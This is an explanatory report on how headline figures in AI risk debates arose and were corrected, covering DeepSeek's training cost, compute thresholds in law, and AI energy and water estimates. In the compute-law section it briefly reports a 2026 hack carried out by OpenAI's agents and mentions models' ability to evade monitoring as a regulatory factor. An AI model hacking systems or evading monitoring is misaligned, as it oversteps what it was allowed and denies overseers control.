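# Widely repeated numbers in AI risk debates and how they were corrected

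## How rough estimates are made and what counts as correcting one

Public debate about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) relies on a few headline numbers. A headline number is the one figure people know from a longer piece of work, and they often quote it without the conditions attached to it there. In the last week of January 2025, for example, newspapers and traders took $6 million to be the cost of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom lost a combined $800 billion in market value on the Monday, according to CNBC's *DeepSeek's hardware spend could be as high as $500 million* (2025). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had given $5.576 million as the cost of the official training only, and had stated in the same paragraph that this excluded earlier research and experiments. By 31 January, *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues,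 2025) had explained to investors that the figure covered only a small part of the real cost.

### Multiplying guesses

Many headline numbers begin as back-of-envelope estimates, made by multiplying or adding a few guessed or borrowed quantities. One of the simplest is DeepSeek's, which is 2.788 million hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips on which most AI training runs) times an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Most estimates have more factors, and less certain ones. The electricity that a chatbot uses in a year, for example, can be estimated by multiplying the number of users, the questions each of them asks, the computation per answer, the energy per unit of computation and an allowance for cooling the building. Hardly anyone outside the company knows any of these five quantities exactly, but the method is attractive because many people can put rough bounds on each.

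Estimating a quantity from its parts has a decent record when the quantity is large and unfamiliar. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate quantities either outright or piece by piece. For the yearly number of car accidents in the United States, outright guesses were off by a factor of 93 on average, and guesses built up from parts by a factor of 1.9. The method helped with five of the six large quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong reported a gain of roughly 20-fold, but this is the median difference between the two error factors. Dividing one factor by the other gives a median improvement of only about four. The method helped with only one of the four small quantities. For yearly immigration from Argentina, guesses built up from parts were off by a factor of 47, compared with 5 for outright guesses, apparently because people found the parts no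 easier to guess than the whole.

Other evidence is mixed. Joaquin Navajas and co-authors, who analysed more than 1,000 online group discussions, found in one of their experiments that groups which chose to split a problem up came closer to the answer. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a review of the method as forecasters use it, is more sceptical. Several critics cited in the review hold that estimating whether something will happen by multiplying the probabilities of steps that must all occur reliably gives too low an answer. This can happen when the estimator forgets how much likelier the later steps become once the earlier ones have occurred.

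A rough estimate can be useful even when its total is inaccurate, because two people who have written down their factors can find out where they disagree. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for training cost to DeepSeek's model and gets about 2.5 million GPU-hours and $2.9 million, compared with the reported 2.8 million hours and $5.6 million. The hours are close, so most of the gap in dollars comes from the assumed price per GPU-hour.

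### How the errors combine

A point estimate is a single best guess. A range means little without a probability. An estimator who gives a 90% range expects it to contain the true value nine times in ten. When even the rough size of a quantity is uncertain, a range is easiest to state as a multiple of the best guess. For example, "three times either way" around a best guess of 100 means about 33 to 300.

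Suppose that each of five factors has a 90% range of three times either way, and that the errors are independent, so that overshooting on one says nothing about the others. Multiplying numbers amounts to adding their logarithms. On that scale each factor's range extends log 3, or about 0.48, to either side of the best guess. Independent errors partly cancel, since some run high while others run low, and the spread of their sum therefore grows with the square root of their number (the calculation is exact if the logarithms follow a bell curve):

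√5 × log 3 ≈ 2.24 × 0.48 ≈ 1.07, and 10^1.07 ≈ 12

The product of the five factors therefore has a 90% range of about twelve times either way. If the best guess is one million, the range runs from roughly 86,000 to 12 million. Measuring one of the factors exactly would narrow the range only to about nine times either way.

If each of the five factors is three times too high, at the top of its range, the product is 243 times too high (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3). The odds that all five land at or beyond the top are about one in three million if the factors are independent, but can be as high as one in twenty if the errors share a cause. Shared causes are fairly common. An estimator may take several factors from one optimistic source, or may want a large total and raise each factor a little. MacGregor and Armstrong call such errors "explosive" and give a milder example, in which two factors that are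 each 20% too high make a product 44% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* repeats the warning specifically for multiplied estimates.

These calculations assume ranges that reflect the real uncertainty, but people tend to make their ranges too narrow. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, advanced programming students predicted how long their own projects would take. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme tails to which the students had given a 1% chance. Splitting the projects into subtasks did not fix this, though pressing the students for generous upper and lower limits helped somewhat. If the true range of each of the five factors is ten times either way instead of three, the range of the product grows from twelve times either way to about 170.

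Multiplying only the point estimates hides this uncertainty. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) illustrates the problem with a toy model of why a galaxy with so many stars shows no sign of other civilisations. In the model, the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Using 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion, which means about a hundred civilisations among 100 billion stars and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, its average is still 0.1, but the galaxy is empty about one time in five, because a few low draws can reduce the product to something like one in 200 billion.

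### Intervals and medians

A confidence interval describes how far the result from a sample may lie from the result the whole population would have given, and a bigger sample makes it smaller. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and got a tighter interval around the average forecast for human-level AI than in the previous year's survey. They attribute this to the larger sample and note that the predictions themselves had not converged, though a reader could easily mistake the tighter interval for growing agreement.

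The word median has two uses in these debates. For a group, it is the middle answer. If five people expect an event in 2030, 2032, 2035, 2060 and 2150, the median is 2035, while the mean, pulled up by the last two, is 2061. For a single forecaster, the median is the date by which that person thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The mode is the single most likely year. A forecaster can give 2027 as the mode and 2030 as the median without contradiction, because the remaining probability may be spread over decades after 2027, with almost no time before it.

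### Five kinds of correction

In this report, a correction is any later information that changes what a reader should believe about a number. Scientific journals use the term more narrowly, but publishers have no standard scheme for classifying updates to papers, according to a 2017 finding quoted in *Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science*, which also mentions one proposal with 13 types. Five kinds are enough for the numbers in AI debates: an arithmetic or unit error, a scope that people misread when they quote the number, better data, a forecaster's change of mind, and events that prove the number wrong. Only the first kind means that the author made a mistake. This distinction matters because people who expect blame are slower to speak up. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* observes that researchers may hesitate to retract their own mistaken papers because the public associates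 retraction with fraud.

Arithmetic and unit errors are often enormous because it is easy to confuse thousands, millions and billions. The journalist Karen Hao (2025) corrected a passage in her book on the AI industry that compared the water use of a planned Google data centre in Chile with that of the local population. The comparison was off by a factor of 1,000 because a government document had labelled cubic metres as litres. Hao accepted that checking whether the figures were plausible would have caught the error. MacGregor and Armstrong admit to an error of the same size. An earlier paper of Armstrong's reported that a radio station had received 66.5 billion cards about chewing gum, when the true number was 66.5 million, and other researchers cited the wrong figure without questioning it.

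People misread a number's scope when they apply a sound figure to something it does not measure, as with DeepSeek's $6 million. The figure's author may still have made the mistake easy to make. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario complained that newspapers had compared their old mode with their new medians and reported the difference as a change of view. They conceded that they had not displayed the comparable figures very prominently.

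Better data can overturn a result that was a fair reading of the evidence at the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in 2025 that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. A later METR study, cited in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), found a speed-up of 4 to 20 per cent, but this does not mean the first result was a mistake. Statistical offices routinely make such changes. The *Statement of compliance with the Code of Practice for Statistics* (2020) from Britain's Home Office announces scheduled revisions that incorporate data unavailable at first publication. The culture department's *Revisions and Corrections Policy* (2026) distinguishes these revisions from corrections of errors, but the department's tables mark both with the letter r, so readers have to check the accompanying note to learn which was made.

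Forecasters should change their estimates when new evidence comes in. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one author moved the median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group used the subtitle to remind readers that it had promised to update in both directions. The old date was not an error, but it is now wrong to quote it as the author's current view.

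Events can also overtake a forecast. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined answers gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of its AI agents had settled the prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). Arriving after 3 years instead of 27 is a large miss, but calling it a refutation is slightly too strong. A median of 2050 leaves half of the probability for earlier dates, and one early arrival counts against the forecast only to the extent that the forecast made it improbable.

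Corrections can be wrong too. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a framework for grading research reports written by AI systems, includes a fact-check of the claim that DeepSeek's model took "2,788M" GPU-hours and $5.6 million. The AI checker correctly flagged the hours as a thousand times too high, but it wrongly labeled the dollar figure a community estimate that did not come from DeepSeek's paper. The paper gives that figure in a table. The human annotator nevertheless marked the whole verdict as correct.

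### Four dates, eight cases

Each case has four dates: publication, when the number first appeared; wide spread, when people outside its original audience began to repeat it; correction, when someone published information that should have changed it; and uptake, when those who repeat the number switched to the new version. The correction lag is the time from wide spread to correction. For the chewing-gum cards, publication came in 1975 and correction came in a footnote in 1994. The date of wide spread is vague, and there is no sign of uptake. Uptake is usually the hardest to date because it is a matter of degree. Scientists are known to keep citing even papers that journals have formally retracted.

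The eight cases concern the cost of training a leading model, the energy and water that AI uses, the help it gives a novice towards a biological weapon, its effect on programmers' speed, the share of researchers who see a 10 per cent chance of extinction, survey dates for human-level AI, the AI 2027 forecast, and an estimate of "more than 10 per cent" from September 2026. Each was chosen because the number mattered in arguments about AI risk or policy, had a traceable source and had been corrected. The cases therefore can't show how often numbers in AI debates are wrong, because they leave out figures that held up and wrong figures that nobody has checked. They also make corrections look faster than they are, because they exclude numbers that have yet to be corrected.

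## What it costs to train a leading model

To train a large AI model, a company runs thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. People measure the size of a training run in dollars or in training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations the GPUs perform. Investors and journalists quote dollars, while lawmakers have preferred operations because the count does not change with chip prices. Most companies keep both numbers secret for their best models, so the figures people repeat are mainly outsiders' estimates. DeepSeek, an exception, published a figure for its V3 model, but people misread it.

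### How DeepSeek got to $5.6 million

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* reports that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on a cluster of 2,048 H800s (a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for sale to China). The main stage therefore took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Adapting the model to longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, took 5,000. DeepSeek priced the total of 2.788 million GPU-hours at $2 each to get its figure of $5.576 million.

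Patel and colleagues note that nobody paid that sum, since DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. DeepSeek also left out its "prior research and ablation experiments", which were a large part of the work. (An ablation removes one component of a model to see what it contributed.) According to Patel and colleagues, one component, a memory-saving technique called multi-head latent attention, took a team several months to develop. DeepSeek also copied reasoning skills into V3 from a model in its R1 series, and the 5,000 hours of post-training can hardly include that model's training.

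### The market fall and the export-control argument

The $6 million figure for training V3 attracted little attention outside the field for a month. It spread after 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, released only four months earlier, and people cited V3's training cost as R1's. By Monday 27 January, traders were reasoning that if a leading model cost $6 million, the American companies spending billions of dollars on chips had bought far too many. Nobody can say how much of that day's fall in Nvidia's and Broadcom's share prices came from the cost figure and how much from surprise that a Chinese company had caught up.

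The traders' conclusion would have been doubtful even if $6 million had been the whole cost. When training gets cheaper, developers may train more and larger models instead of buying fewer chips. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Patel and colleagues thought people were overusing the idea but that it was closer to the truth than a chip glut, because H100 rental prices were already rising.

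People in Washington cited the figure in the debate over export controls, the American rules that have kept Nvidia's best chips out of China since 2022. If $6 million worth of second-best chips is enough to train a near-frontier model, the controls look futile. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a more careful version of this argument. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips, eleven times V3's total, and performed about as well as V3 or worse. The paper concludes that controls cannot completely prevent a country from building near-frontier models. The correction weakens this argument less than it weakened the traders', because the paper compares one training run with another and does not use the dollar figure.

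It is weaker as evidence that the controls do nothing. The same paper quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. Patel and colleagues attributed DeepSeek's large stock of GPUs to the slowness of the controls. High-Flyer, the hedge fund DeepSeek grew out of, bought 10,000 A100 chips in 2021, before any restrictions, and Nvidia later designed new chips to comply with each version of the rules. A company that trained a good model on chips bought before the rules tightened may still struggle to replace those chips.

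### The replies

Corrections came within days. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, quoted DeepSeek's statement of what its figure excluded on the day of the market fall. Two days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei had an interest, since he competed with DeepSeek and argued for tighter export controls in the same essay, but his comparison was the right one. It made V3 several times cheaper. The popular comparison set $6 million against the billions that American companies spend in total, which made V3 look hundreds of times cheaper.

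Some of the remaining gap was due to timing, because many people compared V3 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was seven months older. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability fourfold each year. At that pace, seven months of progress would make a model of the same quality about 2.2 times cheaper to train.

In the best-remembered reply to the $6 million figure, Patel and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. Their estimate covers a fleet of around 50,000 GPUs that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, and the two companies used it for trading, research and answering customers' questions as well as training. Training V3 took 2,048 GPUs, about 4 per cent of the fleet, for less than two months. Spread evenly over 50,000 GPUs, $1.6 billion is $32,000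 each, so buying V3's cluster outright would have cost roughly $66 million. Replacing "$6 million" with "$1.6 billion" as the price of V3 therefore repeats the original mistake in the other direction, by overstating the cost.

Patel and colleagues were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware, but CNBC's headline about this correction read "as high as $500 million", presenting their minimum as a maximum.

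The relevant figure depends on who is building the model. For a company trying to find the next technique, $1.6 billion is the better guide, because that work requires a fleet of chips, a research staff and money for failed experiments. A company or government that only wants to repeat a published recipe needs far less, and $5.6 million is closer to that cost, though still too low. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, illustrates the extra costs. The developers had to run post-training several times to find good settings, and they evaluated the model repeatedly between stages. One tuning step that needed about 18 hours of computing took days because the cluster was unstable. Still, the cost of copying is the more relevant number for judging how many groups could soon train a dangerous model, and commentators who dismissed the $5.6 million as meaningless went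 too far.

### The same mistake in September 2025

DeepSeek's January paper on R1 did not say how much compute the model took. Patel and colleagues suspected that the true number would have revealed more GPUs than the company wanted to admit. On 17 September 2025, the journal Nature published a revised version that put the figure at about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the usual $2 per GPU-hour. News reports presented this as the full cost of training R1, but it covered only the training that DeepSeek added on top of V3. Including V3's training brings the total to about $5.9 million, excluding research. Nature's news story explained this on the day of publication. The figure also counted against Patel and colleagues' theory, since 147,000 GPU-hours is about a twentieth of V3's total and would not require undisclosed GPUs.

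A year after the market fall, some publications quoted V3's figure with its caveats and others without them. The developers of Olmo 3 cite it as a typical example of converting GPU-hours to dollars at market rates, but report elapsed time for their own model instead. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to train their own language model, lists V3 in a table at $5.576 million under "Cost (USD)". In the same table, the entry for another Chinese model, MiniMax-M1, is labeled as covering a single stage of training, but V3's entry has no such label.

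### Estimating operations from outside

The usual formula for training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The six comes from counting. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about twice as many operations while the training program works out how to adjust it. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the estimate is

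6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

The somewhat different formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* give 2.9 × 10^24.

Someone who knows the hardware but not the model can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of GPUs, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours are about 10^10 GPU-seconds, and an H800 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The two methods agree if the chips ran at a third of their top speed, which is typical. But H800s handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast, and DeepSeek trained partly in 8 bits, so an outsider who guesses the wrong number format can be off by a factor of two.

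For the leading American companies, outsiders have to work backwards from prices. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates on the forum LessWrong, describes one for Anthropic's Opus 4 models in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The price of the model, a plausible profit margin and a guess at how efficiently the chips run together suggest how many parameters it uses for each token. Nesov arrived at 650 billion. Assuming 120 tokens of training text per parameter, which Nesov took to be the most economical ratio, the formula gives

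6 × 120 × (650 billion)² ≈ 3 × 10^26

Compute grows with the square of the parameter count because the parameter count also determines the number of tokens. If the model is really 1.4 times smaller, the compute is about half as large.

### How operations entered the law

Training compute appealed to legislators because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No known model had used that much, and outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in May his administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that used 10^26 operations to define "controlled models".

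The European Union set a lower threshold. Under its AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties. The developer can contest this classification, and the European Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

Some US state laws still use the threshold of 10^26 operations. California's legislature first passed SB 1047, which would have covered models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, a narrower law that keeps the threshold and counts any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the 2026 hack by OpenAI's agents. New York also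 uses 10^26, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a frontier AI law.

DeepSeek's published figures for V3 suggest that, at the same efficiency and $2 per GPU-hour, reaching the European threshold of 10^25 operations would cost roughly $17 million, and reaching the 10^26 threshold roughly $170 million. By the end of 2024, the European threshold covered Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta put at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, but not V3, which used 3.3 × 10^24 and was at least as capable.

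### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan 2026). This gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of the models' training compute, which had typically been too high. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

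The statement came in a reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that laboratories agree on limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan objected that this measure leaves out what reinforcement learning adds later. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, though the companies measure loss on different texts. Anthropic wants limits to depend on a combination of factors, including what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring and how much of the work of building new systems AI is doing.

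The disclosure makes clear in which direction the estimates were wrong, but not which ones or by how much, because it says only "most" and gives no figure for each model. It also covers only one company. The LessWrong user backslashN restated it loosely almost at once, writing on 5 December that Anthropic's "frontier models, for the most part" used no more than 10^26 operations. A few hours later Nesov pointed out that the disclosure concerned most of the models released that year, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

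Nesov also revised the estimate for Opus 4, to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × 60 × (450 billion)² ≈ 7 × 10^25

The new figure is about a quarter of the old one. Half of the change comes from the smaller model and half from the lower ratio of text to parameters. Nesov now also suspects that Anthropic trained in 16-bit numbers, which take twice as long to process, so the hardware estimate fell only by half, from 50,000 H100s to 25,000. This is still guesswork, now fitted to a single official statement. Similar errors may affect other calculations that start from public compute estimates, such as estimates of the electricity used in training and some forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

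### What follows for rules based on compute

The inflated estimates gave outsiders a wrong idea of what California's SB 53 covered, but they never changed who had to obey it, because developers count their own operations. The old estimate for Opus 4 was three times the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, and the new one is below it. Anthropic must still publish and follow a safety framework if even one of its models exceeds the threshold. But it has to publish a report with a new model only if that model itself exceeds the threshold, and most of the Claude models of 2026 apparently did not.

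A fixed threshold also covers less as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and about 3 × 10^24 in two. The V3 run was that size, and anyone could have rented the computing power for it for under $6 million. At the fourfold rate that Patel and colleagues cite, the same decline takes about two and a half years.

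This is a greater problem for international agreements than for disclosure laws. backslashN called the news "really bad" for proposals that depend on verifying compute. One of them, Plan A, would make all algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners thought, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that a pause could not last as long. Nesov was less alarmed, arguing that the important quantity is how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable took 3 × 10^26 operations, a rival with methods three times as efficient would still need 10^26 to match it.

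A different response is to regulate a company's total research compute instead of each model's compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress grows with research labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling compute alone then speeds up progress by about 37 per cent. The evaluation group METR had attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. When Tadepalli allows for the extra chips that a company would buy to keep its faster researchers supplied, that share falls below half. Tadepalli takes this as a reason to restrict research compute. Such a rule would apply to the kind of fleet behind SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion, and a company could not avoid it by making its final runs more efficient. The exponents are assumptions, but Tadepalli argues that the conclusion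 does not depend on them.

There is still a good case for keeping thresholds on individual models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends them only as a first filter. A developer that does a large training run must notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results determine what precautions are needed. The filter can be rough if crossing the threshold places little burden on developers. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence for later policy, and a threshold that misses some models still partly serves that purpose. The more a law requires of developers above the threshold, the harder it is to defend a threshold that sorts models badly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, still regards compute as a useful proxy for ability.

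The level of the threshold is harder to settle. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Epoch AI notes that regulators must either handle that many models or keep raising the threshold. Kaplan's statement is an argument against raising it, since most of Anthropic's releases already fall below 10^26. In October 2026 a bill that would use 10^25 was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that Anthropic had written it and that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November Sacks added that the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading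 models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later Kaplan's statement suggested that 10^27 was at least ten times too high for most of Anthropic's models. That correction helps Anthropic if it wants the lower threshold. Sacks's worry about start-ups does not depend on the 10^27 figure, though, because many of them could afford the $17 million it takes to rent the computing power for a run.

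### The four dates

| Figure | Publication | Wide spread | Correction | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.6 million for V3 | Late December 2024 | Week of 27 January 2025 | 27 to 31 January 2025 | Partial: limits given in *Olmo 3*, no label in *Buy versus Build an LLM* |
| $294,000 for R1 | 17 September 2025 | The following days | 17 September 2025 | Unclear |
| Outside estimates of Claude's training compute | Various dates | No single date | 4 December 2026 | Nesov, within about a day; otherwise too early to tell |

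The V3 figure was corrected within four days, and DeepSeek had published what the figure excluded a month before it spread. The R1 figure was corrected on the first day. The estimates for Claude have no clear starting date, and they could not be corrected until Anthropic chose to publish, because only the company knew the true numbers.

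## The energy and water used by AI

Outsiders often use estimates of a model's training compute to estimate its electricity use and carbon emissions, but they also have to guess how efficient the data centre was and what kind of power station supplied it. Answering users' questions takes electricity too. Data centres use water mainly for cooling, and the power stations that supply them use more. The resulting figures concern environmental harm rather than catastrophe, but their spread is unusually well documented because Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, traced the origins of several and counted how often the press repeated them.

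### Five cars

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated the emissions from training several language models. Its first table listed one entry at 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide (284 tonnes), almost exactly five times the 126,000 pounds listed for an average car, including a lifetime's fuel. One author tweeted the table, the tweet spread widely, and outlets including MIT Technology Review and Forbes reported on it. Many readers came to believe that training any AI model emits as much carbon dioxide as five cars.

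The 626,155-pound figure was an estimate for a neural architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of variants of a model to find a better design. Google had used such a search to find the Evolved Transformer. An ordinary training run of the standard Transformer came to 192 pounds, about 3,300 times less. That figure was on the line directly above, but both were under the heading "Training one model", which made the mistake easy to make.

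Google had reported that its search took 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues knew that eight GPUs needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps of the larger Transformer, so they calculated

979 million ÷ 300,000 × 84 hours ≈ 274,000 hours

The emissions estimate came from multiplying the machine's running time by its power draw of 1.5 kilowatts, by 1.58 for the cooling and other overheads of an average data centre, and by the emissions per kilowatt-hour of average American electricity.

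Almost two years later, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), a team that included the Google researchers who had run the search, published the real data in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. The search had emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the estimate and about 6 per cent of one car's lifetime emissions. Most of the gap arose because Strubell and colleagues had misunderstood how the search was run, which made their estimate 18.7 times too high. Google had used a smaller model than they assumed, and an eighth as much data in each step. The remaining factor of about five came from Google's more efficient chips and data centre.

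Elsewhere in their results, Strubell and colleagues list the search as taking 32,623 hours on a single Google chip, ten hours short of the true figure. They left the emissions for that line blank because Google had not published how much power the chip drew. Patterson and colleagues conceded that the original paper on the search had scattered the necessary details over several subsections. They also pointed out that a search only has to be done once. Using the Evolved Transformer in a single later chatbot, Meena, avoided about 15 times the emissions that the search had produced.

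Google had an interest in a lower number, but the same paper put the emissions from training OpenAI's GPT-3 at 552 tonnes, or nearly ten cars. "Five cars" was therefore far too high for an ordinary model of 2019 but too low for the largest model of 2020. Luccioni and colleagues cite Meta's figure of 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, or about 200 cars. Someone who has heard only that the claim was debunked may underestimate the emissions from training a leading model.

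### Ten times a Google search

The best-known figure for a chatbot's energy use is 3 watt-hours per query, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for 18 minutes. De Vries (2023) derived it in two ways in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*.

The first estimate began with John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, who told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times more than a keyword search. He was talking about money, in an article about chatbots' computing bills and how they might affect Google's profits. Multiplying his ratio by 0.3 watt-hours, Google's 2009 figure for an average search, turned the remark into an energy estimate of 3 watt-hours per exchange. Luccioni and colleagues object that Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, and that search engines now work quite differently.

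The second route started from SemiAnalysis's estimate that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers, which would use 564 megawatt-hours a day at full power. Dividing that by 195 million requests a day gives "at most" 2.9 watt-hours per request, according to Global Footprint Network's *Digging Deeper* (2026). Most people who repeated the number left out "at most". The number probably looked reliable because the two routes agreed, although neither included a measurement of ChatGPT's electricity use.

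In February 2025 Epoch AI redid the calculation for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. At two operations per active parameter for each token, an answer of 500 tokens (roughly 400 words) from a model with 100 billion active parameters takes

500 × 2 × 100 billion = 10^14 operations

An H100 chip could do the calculations for one answer in a tenth of a second at top speed, or in about a second at the 10 per cent of that speed that Epoch AI thought realistic. At 1,050 watts, it would use 0.3 watt-hours in a second. SemiAnalysis had assumed a model with 175 billion parameters and answers of 2,000 tokens, and these two assumptions alone make the result of Epoch AI's formula seven times larger. Much of the remaining difference between the estimates comes from older chips and from de Vries's assumption that the servers ran at full power.

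Epoch AI's figure is itself a rough estimate. Other plausible assumptions about the model and its use gave results from 0.1 to 4 watt-hours. A query with a 10,000-token document attached came to about 2.5 watt-hours, and one with a 100,000-token document came to almost 40.

The companies' own figures were close to Epoch AI's central estimate. On 10 June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. He did not define an average query. Mytton welcomed a real number in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query* but complained about the missing details. In August Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot.

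*What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* (Ritchie, 2025) notes that Google also reported that the same prompt had used 33 times as much energy a year earlier. That is about 8 watt-hours in mid-2024, more than double the 3 watt-hours that people were criticising as inflated. Gemini is a different product from ChatGPT, so this does not vindicate de Vries, but 3 watt-hours may have been a fair guess for 2023. If so, the later, lower figures largely reflect better chips and software, and the mistake was to keep quoting the old number as current.

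Altman's average and Google's median also measure different things. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues estimate in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* that a typical query uses 0.31 watt-hours and one that requires long reasoning uses 3.91. If one query in ten required long reasoning, the median would stay near 0.31 watt-hours, but the average would rise to about 0.67.

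Epoch AI's latest estimate is higher because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. The 2025 figure of 0.3 watt-hours had a different scope, so comparing the two doesn't show that chatbots have become twice as wasteful. An American household would still have to send more than 400 such messages a day to add 1 per cent to its electricity use.

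### How the press used the figures

Luccioni and colleagues searched Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption" and read 100 of the articles published by 11 April 2025. Of these, 53 gave the figure of 3 watt-hours or the comparison with a Google search. Another 22 gave some other precise number, often converted into households or light bulbs. The researchers suspect these numbers came from the same source. These 75 articles either mentioned no uncertainty or cited no source. Only five articles called for caution or more openness. The rest gave figures for data centres as a whole or discussed something else.

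The count measures how far the number had spread, but it is weaker evidence that journalists ignored the correction. Epoch AI's estimate was two months old at the cut-off, both company disclosures came later, and many of the articles may have been written before any of them. Searching for a single phrase also favours articles about this number.

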